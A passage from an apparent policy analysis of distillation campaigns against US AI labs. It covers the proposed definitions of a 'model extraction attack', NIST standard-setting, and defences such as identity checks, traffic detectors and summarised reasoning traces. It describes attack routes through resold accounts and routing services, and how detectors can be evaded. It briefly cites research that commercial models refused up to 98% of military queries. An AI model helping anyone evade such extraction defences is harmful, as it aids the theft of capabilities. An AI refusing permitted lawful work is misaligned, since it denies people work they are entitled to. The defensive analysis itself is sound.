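The agencies describe the same general routes that the companies had described: false identities, resellers, and premium subscriptions that whole teams of developers shared. Their combined total of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges is much vaguer than Anthropic's count of about 45 million exchanges for four companies. Their findings list models and skills without the evidence that ties each one to a company. The finding on Alibaba concerns late 2025, so it does not confirm the campaign Anthropic reported for the spring of 2026.

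Some of the agencies' dates conflict with public release dates. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, yet all three are among the models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 models existed. The agencies may have meant the upgrades that DeepSeek issued later in 2025, which would explain the list of models, but the stated period would still be wrong.

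Moonshot's list has problems too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, and counts one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies compiled the lists in a hurry, so I would not rest an argument on any single entry.

The agencies write that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own ordinary software development. That would break Anthropic's rules on who may use Claude, but getting help with a bug does not necessarily involve training a model. Some of the traffic that investigators trace to a Chinese developer could be work of this kind.

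The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek took from American models. Bloomberg reports that V3's full training took 2.8 million hours of chip time, so the $5.6 million is $2 for each hour and doesn't include the cost of data from any source. The agencies are right that the figure understates what V3 cost, but that alone doesn't show how much of the data came from distillation.

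The agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) stresses that this does not mean the government directed them. CNAS had earlier suspected coordination because the three campaigns that Anthropic described used similar methods. That similarity is weak evidence of a central plan, since campaigns by companies that bought access from the same few resellers would also look alike.

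None of the six companies immediately responded, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* (2026). A spokesman for the Chinese embassy, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. The Chinese Commerce Ministry described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter that Washington had politicised, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Neither reply addressed a specific finding.

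### How much distillation explains

The NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of the companies' effort but don't show how much they gained. Anthropic, which has seen traffic from the campaigns, makes the weaker claim that Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

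Among independent researchers, CNAS argues most strongly that distillation matters. It cites Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who has urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. It also notes that American developers buy expert-written data and training environments from companies such as Scale AI and Mechanize, while the industry that sells these is relatively undeveloped in China. Chinese developers may be getting the equivalent from American models. I think this is CNAS's best argument, because Chinese developers need these resources and would struggle to buy them at home.

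The argument from volume is less even. CNAS compares the 150 billion to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimated for Anthropic's first three cases with the 6.4 billion in DeepSeek-R1's entire fine-tuning set. Even a third of the total, it says, would be larger by orders of magnitude. A third would in fact be about 8 to 21 times larger, and the companies did not take equal shares. If their exchanges were of similar length, the amounts come out as follows:

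| Company | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot AI | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | 122 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 |

Judging by these numbers, MiniMax certainly collected enough to matter, and Moonshot probably did. The case against DeepSeek has to depend on campaigns that Anthropic did not count.

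Lambert and Epoch AI both expect a smaller effect, and Moonshot's engineering supports their view because it includes a design that a developer can't get by collecting Claude's answers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this design, in which layers of the model draw on the outputs of earlier blocks of layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this design needed 20% less training computation to match a standard one.

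*On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a position in between. It calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges it closer to the American frontier in post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, than in initial training. Distillation would produce that pattern because it helps most in the later stages, but so would a shortage of chips, which hurts initial training most. CNAS concedes that test scores are similarly ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but Chinese developers may have spent limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

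Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This could eventually be tested, because if distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, effective defences should make Chinese models fall behind. The LessWrong essay found that the gap between Chinese and American models, measured in months, had shrunk by July. But this was not yet a fair test, because the defences had not stopped Alibaba from running a larger campaign than any before it through the spring.

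Distillation appears to help Chinese companies develop new skills sooner, especially in coding and agentic work, but not to replace the base model, the chips or the research. The public evidence does not support calling distillation "core".

### The sponsors' case

Harrigan says the United States leads by six to 12 months and that rivals can copy its models for "5 to 10% of the spend". Outside estimates made when K3 came out fit the low end of his six-to-12-month range. The LessWrong essay put K3 at least four months behind the best closed models, and its central guess was six. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the DeepLearning.AI article.

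The actual difference is probably larger than three points. The essay predicts that K3 will do better on benchmarks than in practical use, and Moonshot admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" in a statement quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Even so, a lead of 12 months is hard to reconcile with these measurements, unless Harrigan is counting unreleased American models. The measurements all date from July, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

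Harrigan's estimate that copying costs 5 to 10% of the original cost is more doubtful. It implies a saving of ten to twenty times, which is more than Epoch AI thinks likely for computing power. A copier still has to build a strong base model, and Moonshot, which Fortune reports raised $2 billion in May, is not a low-budget company. K3's low price, $15 per million output tokens against $50 for Fable, doesn't support his estimate either, because it reflects the cost of running the model and the company's pricing decisions more than the cost of development. Harrigan may be thinking of a company that already has a good base model and wants to add one skill. In that case 5 to 10% could even be too high, because the answers cost so little to buy.

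Whitesides argues that each month of delay gives more time to build safeguards. This argument is stronger because it depends only on there being some delay, not on a particular number. It is most persuasive for abilities that attackers could misuse. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told Johnson that copying a model that has learned to reason about software weaknesses also copies that skill. Once a Chinese developer publishes such a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so any preparation has to happen before the release.

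It is unclear how long the bill could delay Chinese developers. American companies already try to block distillation, so a voluntary standard would add only the measures they are not yet taking. CNAS also warns that once one Chinese developer has copied an ability, others can freely distil it from that developer's models. A standard would therefore achieve little unless it slowed the most successful copier. Any delay would also help only if someone made use of it, so the roundtable on defending infrastructure matters more to Whitesides's argument than to Harrigan's.

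## How NIST would define an attack and write a voluntary standard

NIST would have to define a distillation attack before it could advise anyone on stopping one. A student model trains on a teacher's answers in the same way whether or not the teacher's owner has agreed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, describes the main methods of copying and acknowledges that each also has harmless uses. A definition therefore has to rest on something besides the method, such as the terms the student's developer accepted or how it got access to the teacher.

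### Five tests on four cases

Suppose four developers each train a model on a stronger model's answers. University researchers query a closed model under their own names to study distillation. A company distils its own large model into a cheaper one. An American start-up buys API access from a rival under its own name and uses the answers to train a competing product. A foreign laboratory does the same through resold accounts.

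| Test | University study | Firm's own model | US start-up | Foreign laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms | Depends on the provider | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deception to gain access | No | No | No | Yes |
| Large scale | Sometimes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Intent to build a rival | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer from a listed country | Only if the university is | No | No | Yes, if the laboratory is |

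The university and the start-up are the hard cases in defining an attack. Nobody wants the term to cover a company's work on its own model, and nearly everybody agrees that it should cover the foreign laboratory.

If an attack is defined as a breach of the provider's terms, whether the university's study counts depends on which model it queried. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, but a student model with 3 billion weights doesn't compete with anyone's. The same study would be an attack if the provider banned all training on its outputs. The start-up would breach most large providers' terms, but that looks like an ordinary contract dispute with its rival.

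Scale would not reliably separate attacks from research, though it seems a more objective test. Anthropic counted only about 150,000 exchanges in DeepSeek's campaign. In one of the grading experiments by Hong and colleagues, GPT-5.2-chat was the teacher for about 17,000 maths problems. If each of the teacher's four answers, its list of criteria and each of its eight markings took one request, the experiment used 13 requests per problem, or about 220,000 in all. Any threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek's campaign would then cover that experiment too.

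The university and the start-up differ in intent, which a provider can't observe. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, in April. The bill would allow officials to infer intent from the volume and timing of queries, their concentration on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Researchers who benchmark a new model send thousands of similar questions about one skill in the days after its release, so their traffic would show several of the same signs.

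Deception is the best single test because it picks out only the foreign laboratory, and a provider can check whether a customer's name, location and payment details are genuine. But it misses some attackers. CNAS describes routing services such as OpenRouter that forward requests under their own credentials, so a foreign developer might reach a closed model without lying to anyone. The test also covers people who are not training a model, since many customers of resold accounts only want help with coding or translation.

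An attacker's identity is an easy criterion to write into a statute, and Harrigan and Whitesides included it by aiming the standards at entities of concern. It is much less useful at the API, where attackers hide who they are. If it were the only criterion, a small study that a Chinese university carried out openly would also count as an attack.

### The definitions already in use

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on AI systems defines model extraction as a privacy attack that extracts details of a model's architecture or parameters (its weights). Its example from commercial language models is an experiment that recovered the size of their internal layers and the weights of one layer. This definition would miss nearly every campaign that the companies have reported, because a developer that collects a model's coding answers doesn't learn its architecture or weights.

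Elsewhere the taxonomy discusses "functionally equivalent" copies, which differ from the original internally but perform about as well on the same task. Even this category is too narrow, because training on Fable's outputs, as Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing, could improve particular skills in Kimi K3 without making it equivalent to Fable. NIST adds that extracting an equivalent model is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it in a practical amount of time in the worst case. That difficulty does little to protect a model's owner, since a copier can gain a valuable skill without reproducing the whole model.

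The way NIST words its definition of an attack matters because the agency reuses it in security guidance. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) describes how the agency drafts guidance for AI systems by matching the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in its main security catalogue. If the taxonomy leaves out an attack, the guidance could easily leave it out too.

H.R. 8283 comes much closer to what the companies complain about. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting round access controls, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that specifically prohibit training on the outputs. The definition excludes training that the owner permits. Under this wording, the start-up's product would count as an attack and the university's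 study might, although the bill's sanctions apply only to foreign entities. An amendment that reached the House Rules Committee (2026) in June repeats the bill's definitions, so NIST would probably start from them.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado argues that this definition is too broad. Terms of service are private contracts that vary between providers, change often and can forbid conduct that doesn't threaten anyone's security. Maldonado would require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities, which would clear the university and the start-up. Congress could not achieve this just by deleting the words about terms of service, because the bill's list of access controls also includes "contractual" ones.

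Maldonado's wording would still miss the developer that gets access through a routing service without lying. NIST could cover that case by defining an attack as either account fraud or evasion of geographic limits, and requiring evidence in both cases that the customer is training a model. This definition would classify all four cases sensibly.

NIST also needs less certainty than an official who imposes sanctions. Maldonado points out that a public list of attackers would probably rely on AI companies' disclosures and could harm organisations the government wrongly identified. A provider that suspects copying can ask for identification or slow the account down, and can reverse its decision the next day. A standard could therefore distinguish suspicious activity from confirmed attacks, and recommend milder responses when activity is only suspicious.

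### Research and open-weight models

Maldonado warned in an earlier article, *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, that a badly drafted law could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking and stop American developers from using distillation while foreign ones carried on. This criticism applies less to the AI Cyber Defense Act than to H.R. 8283, because the AI Cyber Defense Act would punish no one. The direct danger is that providers would close researchers' accounts and cite NIST's advice as the reason.

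That would have a real drawback, partly because some of this research helps defenders. A provider that automatically blocked work like Allouah and colleagues' test of reasoning summaries would be less likely to learn that its defence was weak. Maldonado wants Congress to write safe harbours for academic research, security testing and open-source development into the law. NIST has no power to create a legal safe harbour, but it could advise providers to offer approved researchers accounts exempt from automatic blocking.

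Open-weight models should be a simpler case. H.R. 8283 covers only closed models, and the April White House memo recognises a legitimate role for distillation in open-weight development, according to IAPS. CNAS mentions that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its open-weight model Olmo 3, and that OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers. But officials can still get this wrong, as they did in the September advisory when they listed GPT-oss-20b, whose licence lets anyone build on it.

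Second-hand answers are harder to classify. People post closed models' answers online and collect them in shared datasets, and a developer that downloads such a dataset may not know how the person who compiled it got access to the models. H.R. 8283 refers to "querying", so it seems not to cover such a developer. NIST should say so explicitly, or cautious open-weight developers might avoid any dataset of uncertain origin.

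### The copyright objection

The lawsuits Johnson mentions, which media organisations, artists and other creators brought against American AI companies, also bear on the definition. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If NIST defined an attack simply as training on another's work without consent, the definition would cover much of what these companies did to build the teacher models.

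The law treats the two kinds of copying differently. The judge in Anthropic's case held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Another federal judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used a legal publisher's summaries to build a rival research tool, and gave heavy weight to the competition between the two products. That case went to appeal. But owners of closed models can't easily use the Ross precedent, because American law generally gives no copyright in text that a machine wrote without a human author. Maldonado adds that a model's outputs are not trade secrets either. The owners therefore rely mainly on their contracts, which helps explain why so many definitions depend on terms of service.

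The bill's supporters can reply that lying to get past a ban is worse than reading a public web page. This is fair for pages that anyone could open, but it doesn't excuse pirated books. A stronger reply is that even if the companies deserve no sympathy, a copied model with weak safeguards could help someone attack a hospital's network. Both replies support a definition based on deception rather than on consent alone.

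The government also has a consistency problem. In its 2026 AI strategy, the Defense Department asks for models without usage limits on lawful military work, and Maldonado cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries. Officials therefore have a motive to use training to get around the refusals. Maldonado accepts that distilling a model the government has lawfully licensed is different from fraud, but wants Congress to say so.

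### Where the proposal came from

In February 2026, OpenAI made a similar request, asking the government to work with industry "to establish norms and best practices on distillation defenses" (quoted in Mahmood, 2026). Mahmood endorsed the idea that April in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. The paper also suggests that the government and the companies share intelligence on attackers.

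The closest forerunner to the voluntary standard is the AI Distillation Defense Framework, which IAPS proposed in March. NIST would lead the framework, set minimum standards for access controls, detection and monitoring, prevention, and response, and publish interim guidance as attackers changed their methods. The framework would also provide confidential channels for sharing information. IAPS listed it last of three recommendations, after trade restrictions and sanctions. Harrigan and Whitesides have proposed something like the framework without those penalties.

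On 23 April the White House promised to develop best practices with private industry, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. H.R. 8283 would give the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, 210 days to publish a report on how to detect, prevent and respond to attacks. If both bills became law, the department could end up with two sets of guidance and two definitions of an attack, unless it gave the whole job to NIST.

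These proposals differ on who needs help. IAPS wants to help smaller model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one connection), which it thinks lack the expertise to defend themselves. CNAS wants CAISI to write best practices for specialised American developers such as World Labs and Chai Discovery. CNAS also notes that routing services earn money by processing as many requests as possible and have little reason to turn any away. A standard would probably help small developers, by supplying expertise they lack, more than it would change the behaviour of intermediaries, because it can't give them a reason to refuse paying customers.

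### From request to final text

Most documents that people call NIST standards are frameworks and guidelines that the agency drafts with public help. The best-known example is the Cybersecurity Framework. On 12 February 2013, President Obama ordered NIST to produce it within a year. Two weeks later, NIST published a request for information, which drew more than 200 responses. It held five public workshops between April and November, released a preliminary version in October, took written comments for about 45 days, and published the final text on 12 February 2014.

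The Framework tells organisations what to achieve and mostly leaves the method to them. Its first version had 98 outcomes under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome was that an organisation monitors its systems for unauthorised people, connections, devices and software. The Framework referred readers to existing technical standards for the details. A small water company and a large bank could therefore use the same document.

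The format would also suit distillation because it would let NIST leave detection methods out of its public documents. NIST publishes its drafts, so the developers whose attacks it wanted to prevent could read them and send comments. CNAS warns CAISI not to describe detection methods in enough detail to guide adversaries. NIST could state publicly that a provider should detect groups of accounts under common control, while the companies shared the warning signs privately.

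The public process also depends on who takes part. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count over 80 substantive comments on a NIST request about AI agent security. A similar request about distillation would attract the owners of closed models, who have the best evidence and an interest in a broad definition of an attack. Universities and small open-weight developers have less money for lobbying, so NIST might have to seek them out.

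The main weakness of a voluntary standard is how slowly NIST would write it. NIST published version 2.0 of the Framework in February 2024, two years after it asked what to change. A single round of comments can take two months. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, was open for public comment from 27 July to 25 September. Anthropic says MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Specific warning signs would be out of date before NIST finished the first edition, but advice about verifying customers should last longer.

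### Adoption and effect

There is little evidence of what effect even the Cybersecurity Framework has had. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the responsible agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The most concrete result came from the water sector, where the Environmental Protection Agency found that use of the recommended controls had risen by about 32% among 146 utilities. Those utilities had asked for an assessment, so they were probably keener than most, and the figure does not show how many attacks the controls stopped.

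Measuring whether a distillation standard works would be harder still. If companies detected fewer campaigns, the defences might have worked, or the attackers might have become better at hiding. NIST would learn more by running mock attacks both on companies that had adopted the standard and on those that had not.

Companies can also ignore good advice that has been available for years. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026), an article for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, discusses a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It concludes from the published investigations that longstanding practices, such as stronger isolation of the system and better monitoring, could have prevented the incident or reduced the harm. Big developers have a stronger reason to act on distillation, because they lose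 directly when a rival copies their model. They are the most likely to adopt a standard, but also to be doing most of what it recommends already.

### How a voluntary text can become binding

President Trump made the Cybersecurity Framework compulsory for federal agencies in 2017. Contracts can also make NIST standards compulsory for private companies. The Pentagon has frequently required compliance with NIST's cybersecurity standards, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. Defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must follow a NIST publication that would otherwise be only guidance. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had broken such cybersecurity requirements.

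The defence authorisation act for 2026 already directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, and the Pentagon could include NIST's distillation standard in it. Mahmood complains that the framework has no deadline for implementation and applies only to direct military contractors. But several of the largest owners of closed models sell to the Pentagon. Most routing services don't, so they would have to follow the standard only if developers made it a condition of reselling their models.

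State laws tend instead to reward companies that follow such standards. Since 2018 Ohio has given businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or a similar text. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a comparable defence to AI companies that follow NIST's guidance on AI risk. For distillation, the benefit might come through trade secret law, which protects only owners who take reasonable measures to keep their information secret. A company could cite its compliance with NIST's standard as evidence of such measures, although it would first have to persuade a court that the copier had taken a trade secret.

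Insurers seem the least promising route. They often ask about particular security measures before selling a cyber policy, and could add questions about distillation. But these policies usually cover the costs of a breach, such as restoring systems and notifying customers, and exclude the lost value of intellectual property, so most insurers have little reason to care how well a model's owner guards against copying.

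These routes also make a loose definition more worrying. A university that breached an overbroad NIST standard would face no penalty at first, but it could lose money if a research contract later required compliance.

### NIST's work so far and its resources

NIST has started to mention distillation but has not yet published guidance devoted to it. The July draft by Guo and Tomlinson lists "model distillation attacks" among the ways of exploiting a model through prompts, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The 2025 taxonomy recommends limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones to defend against model extraction, but warns that determined, well-funded attackers can get round both defences.

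NIST could build a standard on its existing work. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues from December 2025, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and NIST could add distillation to a later version. NIST already has the authority to do so, because the defence authorisation act for 2021 directs it to develop voluntary standards and best practices for AI. The bill would require NIST to address distillation rather than leave it optional, which matters when an agency has more work than its staff can do.

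NIST has roughly 3,000 staff and a budget of more than $1 billion a year, but only a small part of either goes to AI security. Several hundred employees left in 2025 through dismissals, buyouts and early retirement. In the 2024 fiscal year, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in 2025. A few specialists could write a definition and a list of outcomes within that budget. Testing which defences work would cost more, because NIST would have to collect answers from protected models, train student models on them and measure what the student models had learned.

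## Defences that a standard could recommend

NIST could build on defences that AI companies already use and others that researchers have tested. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI asked American AI companies to do three things immediately: detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks; subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers; and share intelligence with other developers, cloud platforms and API aggregators. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory also covers rate limits, access controls and red-teaming, which means attacking one's own defences to find their weaknesses. These measures vary greatly in how strong the evidence for them is and how much they burden honest customers.

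### Checking customers and limiting resale

Every distillation attack needs accounts, so a provider can begin by making fake ones harder to open. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it described as common routes for fraud. Stricter checks also make access harder for honest people in those groups, because a student or a two-person company often can't produce the documents that a large firm has on file, and some researchers won't want to hand over a passport to query a model.

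Checks like these work mainly by making accounts more expensive. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came through about 24,000 accounts. At $40 per million output tokens, the answers would cost between $6 million and $16 million, based on Lambert's estimate of their length. If a convincing false identity cost $10, the accounts would add only $240,000. At $200 each, they would add $4.8 million, a noticeable expense for a developer. A standard would therefore do more good by specifying checks that are expensive to pass with a false identity than by asking every customer to fill in more forms.

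Resale is harder to control because the provider may know the reseller but nothing about the reseller's customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI call grey-market resellers "transfer stations" and say some aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. A standard could ask providers to permit resale only under contract, and to require each authorised reseller to check its customers and attach a stable identifier to each customer's requests. The identifier need not include a name, so a provider could slow or block one customer without learning who it was. Unauthorised resellers would ignore these requirements, but they would have fewer legitimate services to hide behind.

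A provider can make shared subscriptions less useful by limiting how many sessions each subscription can run at the same time. This has little effect on individual customers, although a programmer who runs several agents at once might reach the limit.

Didit's *The Hydra Account Problem* argues that customer identity has the least published design guidance of any layer of defence. Didit sells identity checks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but academic work on distillation does concentrate on traffic and outputs. NIST could fill part of the gap fairly easily, since it already publishes guidance on verifying identity online.

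### Spotting suspicious traffic

The advisory's warning signs include accounts that log in from many network addresses, run around the clock, use the API out of proportion to their subscription, or reach their maximum use as soon as they are opened, according to Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*. Each sign has innocent explanations. For example, a company that moves a finished product from one AI provider to another could hit its limit on the first day.

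*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) illustrates the problem with the settings for two kinds of simulated account:

| Feature | Distilling account | Honest heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | about 4 | about 5 |
| Requests per session | about 33 | about 25 |
| Use through the API | 95% | 25% |
| Average gap between requests | about 3 seconds | about 12 seconds |
| Variation in the gap | about 8 seconds | about 45 seconds |
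| Variation in how predictable the prompts are | about 0.15 | about 0.8 |

The distilling account sends about 132 requests a day and the honest one about 125, so a limit on volume would not distinguish them. Regular timing and repetitive prompts separate them better. But these are modelling assumptions, and they compare the distiller with a person. A business using a model to sort thousands of invoices overnight would also send regular, repetitive requests.

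Looking at many requests together gives a detector more to work with, since a single question about algebra tells it almost nothing. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure how far a whole window of traffic differs from the provider's normal traffic, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

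$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

*k* measures the similarity of two requests, *x* and *x'* come from normal traffic, and *y* and *y'* come from the window under test. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over many pairs. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 between two normal requests, 0.60 between two requests from the window, and 0.25 between a normal request and one from the window. The result is 0.30 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.40. If the window contained only normal traffic, all three averages would be about 0.30 and the result would be about zero. The detector raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues set this threshold by comparing normal traffic with other normal traffic, so they didn't need examples of attacks.

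The researchers tested the method on 14 pairings of attack and normal traffic. Didit quotes what appears to be their main result, that the detector caught every window containing only an attacker's requests, with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Real campaigns are harder to detect because resellers mix distillation requests with those of other customers.

Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, starts from this weakness. A content test from Khilar's earlier work was right about 94% to 100% of the accounts it named, but it named only 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts. The new method looks for the rest by timing alone. A campaign usually has a fixed number of programs sending requests, and software that decides which account each program uses next. The accounts therefore tend to take turns, which a ratio can reveal:

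$$R = \frac{\text{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i \text{Var}(X_i)}$$

*X* is the number of requests that account *i* has in progress at a given moment, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. If 40 accounts are each busy 20% of the time, each has a variance of 0.16, so the denominator is 6.4. If 40 unrelated people own the accounts, the total number busy also has a variance of 6.4, and *R* is 1. If eight programs that never pause share the accounts, exactly eight accounts are always busy, so the total never changes and *R* is 0. Real programs do pause, so *R* for a real campaign would fall between 0 and 1.

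Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method ranked other accounts by how likely they were to belong to the same campaign. For several kinds of campaign, it achieved an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, both on a test system and among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts in a commercial service's records. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a random campaign account above a random ordinary one. An AUC of 0.92 would still leave many accounts to check, because about 240 of every 3,000 ordinary accounts would rank above the average campaign account.

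The search of the real records failed when it had no known accounts to start from. Some kinds of campaign also leave no useful timing pattern. A legitimate company that spreads one queue of work over several accounts looks exactly like an attacker, so, according to Khilar, timing shows that accounts share machinery but not why they do.

### When most alarms are false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are distilling, and the detector catches 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of the honest accounts, that adds about 10,000 false flags, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

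| False alarm rate | Honest accounts flagged | Distilling accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Anthropic puts the false alarm rate of its classifiers below 0.1% and says it often bans distilling accounts within two hours of an attack starting, as Khilar reports. A standard should make providers state whether their false alarm rate is a share of accounts or of requests, because the difference is large. If it is a share of accounts, the third row of the table is the worst case. If it is a share of requests, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests a day could lose one every day.

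The number of attackers matters as much as the error rate. Anthropic linked 24,000 accounts to its first three cases. If that many of the million accounts were distilling, 70% of the accounts flagged by even the detector with 1% false alarms would be attackers. Nobody outside the companies knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the share probably changes from month to month.

A provider can raise the share of its flags that are correct by narrowing the search. Suppose a stolen payment card links 1,000 accounts to a known campaign, and 100 of them are distilling. The same detector would flag 95 distillers and only nine honest accounts, so 91% of its flags would be correct. This is the best argument for the agencies' third recommendation, because one company may hold the card number while another sees the suspicious prompts, and neither can narrow the search alone. Anthropic already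 gives technical indicators to other AI companies and cloud providers, according to SecurityBrief UK, but IAPS describes such sharing as ad hoc. A standard could at least specify the format and contents of each report, leaving legal protection for sharing to Congress.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but less so when they tend to make the same mistakes. Two detectors with false alarm rates of 1% would together reach 0.01% if their mistakes were independent, while still catching about 90 of the 100 distillers. But a company that runs large automated jobs could easily look suspicious to both, which is another reason to keep the response to a weak alarm mild and reversible. A standard should also let customers appeal to a person, because a false alarm could cut off a hospital or a small business that depends on the service.

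### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can also give attackers less to learn from by summarising a model's reasoning traces. Anthropic measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. According to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student model trained on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point reduction is useful protection, but the student trained on summaries was still strong.

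Removing the reasoning altogether has a larger effect, but only in some subjects. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight student on 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-weight teacher, with and without various defences. When the student saw only final answers, it scored 31.4% on MATH-500, a sample of problems from the MATH benchmark, compared with 67.8% without the defence. Its coding score didn't fall, because a working program contains most of the reasoning that a student needs, and a provider can't withhold the program from a user who asked for one.

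*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries protect even less than such tests suggest. Most tests measure the student immediately after distillation, but a serious developer would then use reinforcement learning. After that stage, students that had learned from summaries improved about as much as students that had learned from full traces. Javaheri and colleagues could run this extra training only on small models, with at most 3 billion weights. Still, the result fits Lambert's description of developers using distilled data as a starting point for further training.

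Replacing reasoning traces with summaries also hurts honest customers. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) points out that traces help people follow, check and learn from a model's work, and that summaries leave out much of the information that makes this possible. Customers lose the most when they want to find out why an agent made a serious mistake.

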